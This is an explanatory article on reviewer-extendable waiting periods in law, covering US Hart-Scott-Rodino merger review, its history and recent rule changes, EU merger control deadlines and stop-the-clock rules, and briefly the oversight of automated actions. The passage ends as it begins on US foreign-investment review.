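# Waiting periods that a reviewer can extend: merger control, regulatory review and the oversight of automated actions

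## Why some actions must wait for a reviewer

A waiting period is a legal rule that requires a person or company to notify a public body of a planned action and then wait before carrying it out. The public body, the reviewer, uses the time to look for harm. If it finds any, it can object, go to court or ask for more time; otherwise the action goes ahead. Governments use waiting periods for company mergers, foreign investments, drug trials and new regulations. The best-known example is the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which requires the parties to most large US mergers to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department, then wait, usually for thirty days, before closing the deal. The agencies can extend the wait when a deal looks doubtful.

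Under most laws, people act first and the authorities punish them or repair the harm afterwards. This places no burden on harmless actors, so a waiting period needs a justification. The history of American merger law before 1976 provides one.

### Mergers that courts could not undo

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which Congress passed in 1914 and strengthened in 1950, forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. It did not guarantee the antitrust agencies a chance to review a deal before it closed. Companies often closed doubtful mergers before the agencies could study them, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* for fiscal year 2025. Even when an agency later proved a merger unlawful, the court often could not unwind it because of the principles of fairness that judges apply when choosing a remedy.

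The case that Congress heard most about concerned natural gas. In the mid-1950s El Paso Natural Gas was the only company bringing gas into California from other states. Pacific Northwest Pipeline, which opened a line from New Mexico to Washington State in 1956, wanted to sell there too. It never got a pipeline into California, but its attempts led to a price cut and other concessions for Southern California Edison, a large buyer. *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Company* (1972), a late ruling in the litigation by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, describes the acquisition. El Paso made an offer for Pacific Northwest in December 1955, which Pacific Northwest rejected. El Paso offered an exchange of shares in November 1956, and by May 1957 it held 99.8 percent of the stock.

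The Justice Department sued in July 1957, two months later. Undoing the purchase would still have been fairly easy, because El Paso had bought only shares and was running the two companies separately, as *Oil & Gas*, a TIME news item from the period, reported. But nothing stopped El Paso from going further during the suit. In August it asked the Federal Power Commission, which regulated interstate pipelines, for permission to take over the assets as well. The Commission agreed on 23 December 1959, and the companies merged eight days later with the government's case still pending.

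The Supreme Court later set aside the Commission's approval, holding that the Commission should have waited for the trial court. The trial court dismissed the government's case without a written opinion. In April 1964 the Supreme Court reversed that dismissal in *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Co* and ordered El Paso to give the company up "without delay". The Justice Department and El Paso then agreed on terms, which the Court rejected in 1967 because they would not restore a competitor for the California market. A new judge drew up a plan in 1968. The Court rejected that plan too, in *Utah Public Service Commission v. El Paso Natural Gas Co* (1969), because it divided the gas reserves wrongly and left El Paso with managerial and financial ties to the new company.

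By 1972 seven bidders wanted the pipeline, and the judge found that the choice among them made no difference to competition in California. Gas had run short across the country, and neither El Paso nor any bidder had a supply to spare for new Californian demand. The competition for those customers, which the suit was about, had therefore disappeared. By December 1974 the successor company, Northwest Pipeline, was joining El Paso in motions to the court, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *United States of America v. El Paso Natural Gas Company* (1975).

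Speaking on the merger law's twentieth anniversary, Baer (1996), then director of the FTC's Bureau of Competition, said the whole case took seventeen years. He repeated a Senate estimate that El Paso earned $10 million for each year it kept the company. He also cited a government lawyer on the case who thought the forced sale had succeeded in the end. It may have succeeded in transferring the property, but the 1972 findings make it very unlikely that it restored the lost competition.

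Congress cited El Paso as an example of a "midnight merger", a deal that companies closed before the government could learn of it, but the government knew about the share purchase within weeks and sued at once. The companies combined their assets nearly two and a half years later, with a regulator's approval. Nothing barred them from doing so while the deal was still under review. John Dougherty, one of the Justice Department's lawyers in the case, made this point to the Senate. He testified that El Paso had rushed to close for a $9 million tax advantage, and that without the merger it could have settled matters in 1964 by selling the Pacific Northwest shares. Instead, ten more years of litigation followed over assets that a single management had by then mixed together.

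El Paso was an extreme example of a common problem. Baer cites the economist Kenneth Elzinga, who studied 39 merger cases that the government filed between 1950 and 1960. Divestiture came about five and a half years after the acquisition on average, and Elzinga judged the relief "unsuccessful" or "deficient" in 90 percent of the cases. Of the four successes he counted, three were mergers that the government had stopped before they closed, and the fourth was a purchase of stock. The government won about nine in ten of its merger cases in roughly that period, so the problem was almost entirely how little a win could still achieve.

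Baer's estimate that the agencies failed to detect close to 70 percent of the problem mergers in time must be too high. He infers it from the government's record between 1956 and 1971, when it challenged 167 mergers but asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that holds things as they are until trial, in only 50. He concedes in a footnote that in some of the other cases the parties had agreed to postpone the deal, which made an injunction unnecessary. Nobody seems to have worked out how much lower the true share is.

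The FTC had already tried a less burdensome remedy. From 1969 it required large companies to report mergers in advance on a four-page form, but it could do little about those mergers because it had no power to make the companies wait. This gave them little reason to answer its questions quickly and a strong incentive to close the merger before it finished asking.

Baer contrasts this with a gas case from 1995. Questar, the only carrier of natural gas to Salt Lake City, wanted to buy half of Kern River, its one possible competitor there. The FTC investigated before the deal closed and found that Questar had already lowered prices to some large customers to keep them from switching. The Commission authorised a suit for an injunction, and the parties abandoned the deal within months. Baer was praising his own agency's work, and no court tested the FTC's reading of the deal because the parties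 dropped it. Still, Kern River remained a separate company and went back to soliciting customers, which Pacific Northwest never had the chance to do.

### The parts of a review clock

Every review period starts with a notice, which has to be complete because the reviewer's first judgement is based on little else. In 1995 Automatic Data Processing, a payroll and data company, filed for a merger without any of the internal studies of competition that the American form requires. The FTC learned of the missing papers only after the deal had closed and members of the public had complained about its effects. The company later paid $2.97 million to settle.

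The notice starts the initial waiting period, a short wait that applies to every notified action. The reviewer uses this period mainly to decide which cases need a closer look, and doesn't have to finish that look before the period ends. The reviewer can also change the length of the wait. In American merger law, an agency can end the wait early by granting early termination, or extend it by issuing a second request, which is a demand for more documents and data.

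An extension must end, so a law can either fix a date or name an event that restarts the clock. For US mergers, that event is substantial compliance, the point at which the parties have answered the second request fully enough for the final waiting period to begin. Baer credited Congress with building in a strong incentive to answer quickly. Companies that respond slowly delay only their own closing, so the agency gets a degree of cooperation that it rarely gets after a merger has closed. This arrangement also gives the agency considerable power, because it writes the questions and a longer list means a longer wait.

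The law needs a default on expiry, a rule for what happens if the last waiting period ends and the reviewer has said nothing. Permission by silence lets the action go ahead, while prohibition by silence bars it until the reviewer approves. US merger law uses permission by silence. Latimer, a Washington lawyer, recounts in *Premerger Notification* (1979) that the agencies had asked for an automatic stay since the mid-1950s. The stay would have let the government block a merger until the end of the trial merely by certifying to a court that the public interest required it. The Ford administration opposed the idea, several senators filibustered, and the final act gave the agencies only an early hearing on a preliminary injunction. An agency that wants to stop a deal must therefore persuade a judge before the waiting period ends.

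Latimer thought that losing the stay had removed the law's main purpose and left only a notification device. If Baer's account is right, later experience went against him, because the agencies had the documents before a deal closed and could often get the parties to settle or abandon it without a full trial.

Finally, a waiting period protects only if a company would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it, whether through a fine or a court order to undo the deal. The 1976 act set the fine at up to $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a full year. El Paso reportedly drew $10 million a year from its purchase, so a company in its position would have come out ahead by closing early and paying the fine. Baer worried about this, and in 1996 the FTC was investigating parties he suspected of closing early because they had judged the fine worth paying.

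### Fixed and extendable windows

A fixed window is a waiting period of set length that the reviewer cannot lengthen. An extendable window is one that the reviewer can stop, restart or lengthen in an individual case.

Suppose a town requires owners to notify its tree officer before felling a large tree. She receives forty notices a month and can clear thirty-six at a glance. The other four trees may hold protected bats, and a bat survey takes thirty days. With a fixed waiting period of ten days, the forty owners wait a total of 400 days, but the four trees can be felled before their surveys are finished. A fixed period of thirty days leaves time for the surveys but raises the total to 1,200 days, nearly all of it for trees that need no survey. If the officer can instead extend a ten-day period by twenty days when she suspects bats, thirty-six owners wait ten days and four wait thirty. The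 total is 480 days, and the bats are as safe as under the fixed thirty-day period.

This calculation assumes that she spots the bat trees at first glance. If she recognises only three of the four, the fourth is felled on day eleven, whereas a thirty-day window would have given the neighbours nearly three more weeks to call her. If nothing discourages her from extending and she fears blame for a dead bat, she may extend all forty, and the total wait goes back to 1,200 days. Her workload matters too. Reviewer capacity is the number of cases the available staff can examine properly in a given time, and after a storm ninety notices might arrive in a week. Ten days may then be too short even for a first glance at each one.

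If the officer falls ill for a month and nobody replaces her, permission by silence allows owners to fell every tree awaiting her review, including those where bats live. Prohibition by silence protects the bats, but it also prevents an owner from removing a dead elm that leans over somebody's roof. The default decides whether the burden of a slow or absent reviewer falls on the people the review protects or on the people who want to act. It also changes how useful the power to extend is. When silence means permission, an extension is the officer's easiest way to protect a tree she is unsure about. When silence means prohibition, she can protect the tree by doing nothing, so a formal extension does little more than tell the owner when to expect an answer.

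Real reviewers face a milder form of the storm problem. Before the 1976 act passed, congressional committees expected it to cover about a hundred mergers a year, but Latimer reports 560 in little more than the first six months. FTC staff had come much closer, estimating 650 to 750 a year. By Baer's figures, reports reached 861 in fiscal 1979, the first full year, and 3,087 in fiscal 1996. The FTC counted 2,006 in fiscal 2025. The initial wait for most deals is still thirty days, as it was in 1979. Congress never tied its length to the workload, so the agencies have had to adjust by choosing which cases to extend or release early. Latimer complained that most of the firms filing were doing small deals of little or no antitrust significance. He was writing mostly about paperwork, but the objection applies equally to delay.

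Automated actions now raise the question of whether a wait that is based on reviewers' capacity and extended when they suspect a problem protects better, with less delay, than one fixed wait for every case. These actions are steps that software, including AI agents, takes without a person deciding on each one. Software can take them faster than any staff can check them, and some, such as payments or deletions, are hard to reverse. A short hold that a reviewer could extend would give people time to step in, but the reviewer would have to pick out the few doubtful steps from a far larger number than any merger agency has ever had to sort.

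## The Hart-Scott-Rodino clock, step by step

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act is at 15 U.S.C. 18a, in the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade* title. The FTC's procedural rules for it are in the Code of Federal Regulations at 16 CFR part 803, *Transmittal Rules*. Suppose two manufacturers, large enough for the Act to cover, agree that one will buy the other for $300 million.

### The first thirty days

The buyer and the seller each file a form with both the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Each also swears that it has signed a contract or letter of intent and intends in good faith to complete the deal. The buyer pays a fee, which for a deal of this size is $100,000 before inflation adjustments. The waiting period begins on the day the later filing arrives. A filing that arrives after 5 p.m. is treated as received the next business day, and one that breaks the rules does not count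 until the company corrects it.

The initial waiting period lasts thirty calendar days. It ends at 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on the thirtieth day, or on the next business day if the thirtieth falls on a weekend or holiday. The period is only fifteen days for bankruptcy sales and for cash tender offers, in which a buyer publicly offers shareholders cash for their stock, presumably because a month's delay can do more damage to a failing business or an open offer.

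Only one agency investigates a given merger. The agencies decide which one in a step called clearance, based largely on their experience of the industry. For example, the FTC typically takes hospital deals, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Healthcare Quarterly Update Q3 2026* (2026). The rules forbid the two agencies from both sending a second request to the same company. The Act adds no days for clearance, so time spent on it comes out of the thirty-day waiting period.

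Agency staff can call a company to clarify something on its form, but this does not lengthen the wait. To get more time, the agency must issue a formal second request before the initial period ends. The rules require the company to name a contact who will be available during business hours, so it can't avoid the request by being unreachable. A call or email to that person is enough, provided the agency also sends written confirmation before the period ends.

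The agencies can also shorten the wait by granting early termination, either at a company's request or on their own initiative. Normally, they can do so only after all the filings are in and both agencies have concluded that they will take no further action during the wait. They must publish a notice of each grant in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, so a company that wants to keep its deal quiet may prefer not to ask. A second request automatically denies any pending application. The agencies can also stop granting early termination, as they did in February 2021, according to Legal 500, before resuming four years later.

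Most reviews end at this stage. The agencies issued 41 second requests in fiscal 2025, about one for every fifty reported deals, according to Mondaq's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity And Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*.

### How a second request sets a new date

In a worked example in the FTC's rules, the agency sends second requests to both companies on day 26 of the wait. One company answers on day 35 and the other on day 44. The wait ends thirty days after the last answer, on day 74.

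The wait ends 48 days after the request, because the companies took 18 days to answer and the agency then has 30. The quicker company's nine-day lead did not shorten the wait, which would have ended on day 65 if both companies had answered on day 35. If the slower one had needed 180 days, the wait would have ended on day 236. The agency would still have had 30 days after the last answer, though it could have spent the extra months interviewing customers and competitors.

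Eighteen days is optimistic for a large deal. When the health insurer UnitedHealth agreed to buy Change Healthcare, a health technology company, the Justice Department sent its second request in late March 2021. PYMNTS reported that the companies had still not certified compliance by early August. The length of the wait therefore depends largely on how quickly the parties comply, though the agency's questions limit how fast they can go.

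In a tender offer, only the buyer's answer counts towards the end of the wait, even if the agency also questions the target company. Otherwise a target that did not want to be bought could hold off the buyer indefinitely by not answering. The target must still answer within a reasonable time. The same exception covers the seller in a bankruptcy sale. In cash tender offers and bankruptcy sales, the final wait is ten days instead of thirty.

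Under the Act, a company can start the final wait without producing every document if it hands over what it has with a statement of reasons for what is missing. The statement must explain why the company cannot answer in full, what documents a full answer would have contained, who has them and what the company did to find them. For each document it withholds as legally privileged, the company must identify the document, its author and its recipients.

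The Act refers to substantial compliance in the part on the courts' powers, not in the sentence that starts the final thirty days. If the agency applies and the company has failed "substantially to comply", a federal district judge must extend the wait until the company does comply. The agency cannot extend the final thirty days itself, so if it believes an answer is inadequate and the company disagrees, it may eventually have to persuade a judge.

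Before that, the agency can send the answer back as deficient, and under the rules the final wait then runs from the day a proper answer arrives. The company can petition a senior official who has no direct responsibility for the case, arguing that it has substantially complied, or that the request is unduly burdensome or repeats earlier questions. The review is not independent, because the official works for the agency that wrote the request. Still, a company with a strong case would probably rather petition than close the deal in defiance and argue about the fine later.

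If a company stops answering, its notice lapses eighteen months after the agency received it. Both companies must then file again to revive the deal.

### Extensions that the companies grant

The companies can also lengthen the wait themselves. Suppose that on day 26 of our $300 million merger the staff are nearly satisfied but want to talk to two more large customers. A second request would give them time, but it would force the companies to spend months searching their files. The buyer can instead use pull-and-refile, withdrawing its notice on day 28 and filing again on day 30, which starts a new thirty-day wait. The staff finish their calls, and the wait ends on day 60 without a second request.

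A buyer that withdraws and refiles its notification risks wasting a month. If customers complain, the agency can issue a second request during the new waiting period, and the companies will have gained nothing from the delay. But buyers often find the risk worthwhile when they think the staff's doubts are small and easy to answer.

The FTC wrote the withdraw-and-refile procedure into its rules in 2013. A buyer can refile without a new fee only once, no later than the second business day after withdrawing, and only if the deal has not materially changed. It must withdraw before the initial waiting period ends and before any second request. The seller cannot use the procedure.

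A timing agreement usually comes after a second request. The companies promise not to close until after the statutory wait has ended, typically 60 to 120 days after they comply with the request. In August 2021 UnitedHealth and Change promised not to certify compliance before 15 September and not to close for 120 days after that, unless the Justice Department finished its review sooner. The earliest closing date was therefore in mid-January 2022, almost ten months after the second request. Without the agreement, the Act would have allowed them to close 30 days after complying.

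Companies sign these agreements because the agencies offer, in return, to limit the second request's search to an agreed list of people, whom lawyers call custodians. Taken literally, the request could require a search of every employee's files. Davis Polk, a law firm that advises merging companies, describes this exchange as long-standing practice. The firm also reported that the FTC had at one point begun to require 120 days, although the FTC's published model suggested 60 to 90.

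Without a timing agreement, companies can force the agency to decide by answering its request for information quickly. Once they comply, it has thirty days to sue or let the deal proceed. A timing agreement takes away most of this power. Signing is voluntary, but JD Supra noted of an earlier Justice Department model that a company that tried to avoid one might push the Department into preparing for litigation. The agency negotiates from a strong position because it writes the burdensome request and then offers to lighten it.

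The agencies also get a promise about litigation. In the Antitrust Division's standard contract, the companies agree that if the Division sues to block the deal, they will not close until ten days after a court enters judgment, and only if the judgment allows it. The Division therefore does not need to ask for a preliminary injunction. This comes close to the automatic stay that Congress refused to give the agencies in 1976. The companies consent to this delay, but their consent matters less when the alternative is a search of everyone's files.

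### When the wait runs out

If the waiting period in the FTC's example has not changed again, it ends at 11:59 p.m. on day 74. The companies can close the next day without a letter of approval. Unless a timing agreement is in place, an agency that wants to stop them will usually need a preliminary injunction quickly. The Act speeds this up a little by requiring the court to assign one judge to the whole case as soon as the agency files its motion and certifies that the public interest requires interim relief.

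The permission lasts for a year. If the buyer has not completed the purchase by then, it must file a new notice and wait again. This prevents a company from closing based on a review that market changes have made out of date.

An agency can still challenge a merger after the waiting period expires. Under the Act, its failure to act during the wait "shall not bar any proceeding" at any time. A company may therefore close on day 75 without any assurance that the merger is lawful. This makes it less risky for an agency to let a doubtful deal through for lack of time, but suing afterwards raises the same difficulties as the El Paso case.

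State governments can sue as well. The Justice Department did not challenge Nexstar's purchase of TEGNA, another owner of television stations, and the deal closed. A group of state attorneys general and the satellite broadcaster DIRECTV then won a preliminary injunction that requires Nexstar to run TEGNA as a separate business until the case is decided, according to Mondaq's *US M&A Activity*. The court accepted the concern that combining the companies would make them harder to separate later. Washington and Colorado now require some companies to send the state attorney general a copy of the federal notice. Neither state imposes its own waiting period, but the copy lets state lawyers start work before the federal one ends.

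Companies that close early face a daily fine. The maximum in the Act's text is still the 1976 figure of $10,000, but inflation adjustments have raised it above $50,000. If our manufacturers closed two weeks early, they would risk a fine of more than $700,000, which is small beside a $300 million purchase. The larger deterrent is probably that an agency could still sue to undo the deal, with evidence that the companies had ignored the law.

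A company might also try to avoid starting the clock at all. In July 2026 the FTC announced a $12 million settlement, subject to court approval, with two medical device makers, Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech. According to Legal 500, deals above $119.5 million required a notice at the time, and Edwards agreed to pay $115 million plus later milestone payments for a Genesis subsidiary and to invest $25 million in Genesis. The FTC alleged that the purchase and the investment were one deal, big enough to report.

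### What Congress changed in 2000

Congress originally gave the agencies twenty days to study the companies' complete answers to a second request. In 2000 it lengthened this to thirty. Under the old limit, the merger in the FTC's example could have closed after day 64. Congress also provided that a wait ending on a weekend or holiday would run to the next business day. Before that, a company could have reduced the staff's working time by choosing its dates to make the wait end on one of those days.

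The same amendments reduced the reviewers' workload. Before 2000 a purchase could require a notice if it involved more than $15 million of stock and assets, or at least 15 percent of the other company. Congress replaced these tests with a minimum of $50 million, which now rises with the size of the economy. The change partly answered Latimer's complaint about small deals and gave the staff more time for each remaining case without making anyone wait longer. However, some smaller deals would now close without review.

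The internal appeal to a senior official also dates from these amendments. Congress told the agencies to review their procedures within ninety days and remove unnecessary burden and delay. It gave reviewers ten more days, but also gave companies a way to resist the requests that took up far more time.

### A fuller notice, and its loss in court

The notice form changed little for nearly fifty years. In 2023 the FTC proposed a much larger one, arguing that its staff needed more information to carry out the first review "efficiently and effectively". The commissioners, including the Republicans who had criticised the proposal, unanimously adopted a reduced version in late 2024, and it took effect on 10 February 2025. Mondaq counts more than twenty new or updated requirements, including written descriptions of where the companies compete and how they supply each other, a wider set of internal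 documents, and disclosures about foreign subsidies.

The new form kept the thirty-day waiting period but gave staff more information at the start of it. Under the old form, a reviewer whose notice contained too little information had to ask for voluntary help, hope the companies would withdraw and refile, or issue a second request. A fuller notice might let her clear a harmless deal sooner and recognise a harmful one before the period ended. But every filing company had to bear the cost, including the great majority whose deals would never have drawn a second request.

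The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and on 12 February 2026 Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck down the whole rule (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2026). According to MLex's *US FTC didn't show HSR rule's claimed benefits 'reasonably outweigh' costs* (2026), he held that the FTC had exceeded its authority because it had not shown that the benefits would "reasonably outweigh" the costs. He also found the rule arbitrary and capricious, the usual legal standard for striking down a badly reasoned regulation. Mondaq quotes his observation that the FTC "could not identify a single illegal merger" in 46 years that the new form would have prevented.

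This is a serious gap in the FTC's case. The agency can still sue after the waiting period expires, so if it kept missing illegal mergers because it lacked information, it should have found at least a few of them afterwards. But staff rarely go back to study deals they let through, and a merger that nobody noticed at the time is not easy to find later. The test also overlooks the possibility that better notices would spare some harmless deals a second request. The FTC could in principle have measured that benefit, for example by comparing how often its staff needed extra information under each form.

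The FTC appealed. On 19 February the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, suspended the ruling while it considered whether to keep the new form in force during the appeal. On 19 March it declined to keep the form in force. Greenfield, Lange and colleagues (2026) report in *What's Old Is New Again* that the FTC immediately began accepting the old form again, while still allowing companies to use the new one. Reviewers therefore went back to starting most cases with the kind of information they received before February 2025. The official online text of the rules still included the 2024 amendments in August 2026, so this change is easy to miss.

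In late March the FTC asked for public comments on another revision, which it said it would pursue whatever happened in the appeal. It later told the Fifth Circuit that it expected to publish a formal proposal by the end of 2026, and the court agreed to pause the case in the meantime. In November the FTC was still reviewing the comments and had not published a proposal, according to the National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*, and the pause was due to last until 31 December. Mondaq estimates that a new form would take effect in early to mid-2028. That seems plausible, since the last overhaul took effect twenty months after it was proposed.

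### The Justice Department's new timing agreement

On 23 July 2026 the Antitrust Division announced a return to "targeted" second requests and published a new model timing agreement. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Resumes Targeted HSR Merger Review Process* presents the change as a way to cut costs without weakening investigations. Companies can first submit the material on the questions most likely to decide the case. After reading it, the Division can close the investigation, narrow the second request or insist on a full response.

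Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, describes the change as a formal version of the "quick looks" that the Division already used. The contract now sets a timetable for them. Under the text that the Department of Justice (2026) published, senior officials must offer the companies a meeting within 21 days after both have finished their priority production, the Division's name for this smaller set of material. The Division must tell them its decision within 14 days after the meeting. If the Division meets both deadlines, the companies have an answer within 35 days after they finish.

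Steptoe, another law firm, points out that the two commitments start only when the slower company has finished, and the model sets no deadline for finishing. The Division alone decides which issues are potentially decisive. If it asks for a long list of files, the companies may do most of the work of a full answer before the 35 days begin, and then have to do the rest anyway. They can end the fast track at any time by certifying full compliance, so a company worried about this can keep preparing the complete answer in parallel. Doing both saves time but gives up much of the cost saving.

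The fast track gives the reviewer less information, but sooner. This works well if the staff have identified the right question. If the real harm lies in a product or region they did not ask about, they may close the case without seeing the evidence. They also have little time to check what they receive. The Division can include a passage in the contract in which the companies acknowledge that discovering gaps in the priority production is not practicable at this speed. The Division relies instead on a company official, who certifies under penalty of perjury or before a notary that the response is complete.

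Companies that don't use the fast track, or don't settle matters on it, must comply with the second request in full. For these companies, the new contract replaces a July 2022 version that the Division never published. Dale Collins, a law professor at Georgetown, obtained it from the Department of Justice (2022) through a freedom of information request. The main terms changed as follows.

| Term | 2022 model | 2026 model |
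|---|---|---|
| Earliest closing after both companies comply | 90 days | 60 days |
| Notice to the Division before closing | 10 days | 14 days |
| People whose files each company must search | 20, plus up to 5 more | Negotiated in each case |
| Depositions, or sworn interviews, of company staff | Up to 12 per company | Negotiated in each case |
| Preparation time before trial that companies must request | At least 150 days | No set minimum |

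The 2026 text cuts the Division's time after companies certify compliance from 90 days to 60, which is still twice what the Act provides. The Division may lose less than 30 days with the most important data, however, because both contracts require a company to hand it over some time before certifying. The 2022 text required detailed sales records at least 30 days before certification, which gave the Division 120 days with them before the companies could close. The 2026 text allows the Division to negotiate for the same records 45 days before certification. If it succeeds, it will have 105 days with them, 15 fewer than under the 2022 text.

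The contract also sets a procedure for disputes about substantial compliance. Suppose a company certifies on day 200 after filing. The staff have twenty days to object in writing. The company then has five days to fix the problem or deny that one exists, and the Division has seven more to issue a formal notice or drop the point. If the Division issues the notice and the company supplies the missing documents on day 250, the compliance date moves to day 250 and the earliest closing date moves from day 260 to day 310. The company must still respond to an objection made after the twenty days, but the dates don't change. These rules give the staff a strong reason to check the answers early and the company a strong reason to get them right.

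By November 2026 there was very little evidence about how the new process works. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward said it had gone "extremely well". Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026) points to a merger investigation that the Division closed on 19 August as a sign of faster decisions, but that was less than a month after the announcement, and the case could easily have been a simple one. The new contract binds only the Justice Department. The FTC has no equivalent fast track, so the two manufacturers could use one only if the Justice Department took their case during the first thirty days.

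## Review clocks in European merger control, foreign investment, securities and drug trials

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, nobody knows at the start of an investigation when it will end, because the final thirty days start only after the companies' last answer. European merger law instead gives the reviewer a fixed number of working days for each stage, and a merger counts as cleared if the reviewer misses the deadline.

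### The two phases of a European merger review

The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, reviews mergers under the Merger Regulation, Regulation 139/2004 (European Union, 2004). Companies with large enough sales must notify the Commission of a merger and may not complete it until the Commission clears it or its deadline for a decision passes.

Phase I lasts 25 working days, starting on the working day after the Commission receives a complete notice. By the end of it, the Commission must either clear the deal, with or without conditions, or open a Phase II investigation because it has "serious doubts". Phase I grows to 35 working days if a member state asks to take over the case, or if the companies offer commitments to remove a competition problem, such as selling a factory. The Commission can't add days just because it is unsure, so if it still has serious doubts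 on the last day, it must open Phase II to keep the deal on hold.

Phase II lasts 90 working days, or 105 if the companies offer commitments on or after the 55th day. This gives companies that want a quick decision a reason to offer commitments early, and gives officials time to assess late offers. The companies can also request one extension in the first 15 working days, and after that the Commission can extend the period if they agree. These extensions can't add more than 20 working days in total, so Phase II can last up to 125 working days and the two phases together up to 160, or 32 weeks excluding holidays.

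Article 10, the European Union's *Time limits for initiating proceedings and for decisions* (2004), has set these limits since 1 May 2004, and Chambers' legal guide *Merger Control 2026* (2026) gives the same periods.

The agreed extension resembles an American timing agreement, but its length is capped. The companies still negotiate from a weak position because the Commission can prohibit a merger without first persuading a judge. If they refuse twenty extra days, the Commission may prohibit the merger based on whatever evidence it has by then.

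If the Commission misses a deadline, the merger counts as compatible with the common market and the companies may close. Companies may also close when the American waiting period ends, but the American agencies can still sue afterwards. The Commission could not easily undo the effect of a missed deadline, so it has more reason to keep track of its deadlines.

A company that closes a merger before the European waiting period ends can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whereas American law sets a daily amount. The Commission fined the telecoms company Altice €124.5 million for taking over PT Portugal before notifying the deal, and the Court of Justice later cut this to €115.5 million. The Commission can also order the companies to dissolve the merger. In a public bid, the buyer may acquire shares on the market during the review if it notifies the Commission without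 delay and does not vote the shares. The Commission can permit it to vote them to protect the value of its investment.

### How the Commission stops the clock

A fixed deadline gives companies a reason to answer slowly. The regulation addresses this with a stop-the-clock rule, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/914* (2023) sets out in detail.

The Commission normally begins with a simple request for information, with a date for the answer. If a merging company misses the date or answers only in part, the Commission can demand the information by formal decision. That decision suspends the review deadline retroactively from the date in the simple request.

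Suppose that in Phase II the Commission asks for sales data by working day 40. The company sends half of it, the Commission adopts its decision on day 46, and the rest arrives on day 70. The suspension covers days 41 to 70, including the six days the Commission took to react, so the deadline moves by 30 working days, from day 90 to day 120. When the clock restarts, the Commission has only the time it had left before, whereas an American agency gets its full final thirty days.

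The Commission can also stop the clock if a company obstructs an inspection or fails to report an important change in the facts. It can't stop the clock because a competitor or customer is slow to return a questionnaire, unless one of the merging companies is to blame. The clock also restarts if the Commission tells the companies that it no longer needs the missing material. The Commission must process what it already has within a reasonable time so that it can tell whether it still needs the rest.

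Ormosi (2009), in *Are all mergers equally delay-averse*, points out that the regulation sets no time limit on a suspension. A suspension can therefore last much longer than the periods in Article 10. Dechert (2021), a law firm that tracks merger reviews, reported that the Commission had stopped the clock for more than 200 working days in its review of Hyundai's purchase of the shipbuilder Daewoo. In another shipbuilding case, Fincantieri's bid for Chantiers de l'Atlantique, the clock stopped for 216 working days, more than twice the basic length of Phase II. The companies withdrew that deal more than four years after announcing it.

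A slow company can in principle end a suspension by answering the reviewer's questions, but the reviewer decides how much to ask, as with a second request.

### The unlimited phase before filing

The review clock does not start until the Commission has a complete notice. The form, Form CO, often exceeds 100 pages and can exceed 1,000 in a complex case, according to Chambers. If the Commission finds that important information is missing, the notice takes effect only when that information arrives. Incorrect or misleading information counts as missing.

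Companies therefore discuss a draft notice with officials before filing. These pre-notification talks are voluntary. DG Competition, the Commission's competition department, suggested in its 2004 guidance, *Best Practices on the conduct of EC merger control proceedings*, that companies begin them at least two weeks before filing. The department asked for five working days to read a nearly complete draft. It observed that the notices it rejected as incomplete usually came from companies that had held few talks or none.

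Two weeks proved optimistic. In *Real review timetables under the EU Merger Regulation*, Cook (2017) measured the time between the public announcement of a deal and its formal notice, for deals that the Commission decided in Phase I. The average rose from 54 days in 2000 to 83 in 2016. Under the normal procedure, which excludes the simplest cases, it rose from 53 days to 112. The share of all Phase I cases that took more than 100 days rose from 11 percent to 32 percent.

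Cook is a lawyer who represents merging companies, and he used announcement dates because the dates of the talks are confidential. His figures are too high when a company was in no hurry to begin talks, and too low when it approached the Commission in secret before the announcement. He thought the second error was more common. Neither error seems likely to explain a doubling, though companies that were also waiting for approvals in other countries may have become less hurried over these years.

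The difference between the formal time limit and the actual length of a merger review is greatest in difficult cases. The Commission's formal limit for Phase I cases that end with commitments is 35 working days, or seven weeks. In 2025 such cases took an average of 11.9 months from announcement to decision, according to Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026), and ten of those months came before the companies formally notified the deal. In the year's only two Phase II cases, the time before filing averaged 8.4 months, longer than the formal review.

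These were 11 cases in a year with 384 filings. The Commission used simplified procedures for nearly 90 percent of the cases it concluded. Chambers estimates that the talks in such cases take perhaps a week or two, and parties to the simplest deals can skip them. The latest figures are also lower. Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026) reports about 7.8 months from announcement to decision for Phase I cases with commitments, but only two such cases ended that quarter, too few to establish a trend.

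The legal deadlines help to explain the long talks before filing. Phase I is equally long for a simple deal and a hard one, so officials who accept a hard case before they understand it may run out of time. Chambers gives this as the reason the Commission does so much of its work before filing. The companies go along because a rejected notice would delay them anyway, because thorough talks may spare them Phase II, and because they know the same officials will decide the case.

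The talks before filing work as an extra first phase. The companies can't close during them, since the ban on closing applies from the moment they agree the deal. In Phases I and II, a deal is cleared if the Commission misses its deadline, but the talks have no deadline, so the companies can be kept waiting for as long as officials keep asking questions about the draft. They could file anyway and risk the Commission rejecting the notice, but few want to start a review that way.

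A reviewer could limit pre-notification talks without abolishing them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has set a target of 40 working days for its pre-notification period, down from an average of 65, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The target is not legally binding, so a company does not automatically get clearance if the authority misses it.

### Foreign investment in the United States

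The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal departments, led by the Treasury, that examines foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. Its review lasts up to 45 days. A 2018 law raised this limit from 30 days, according to the notes to the statute in the U.S. Code.

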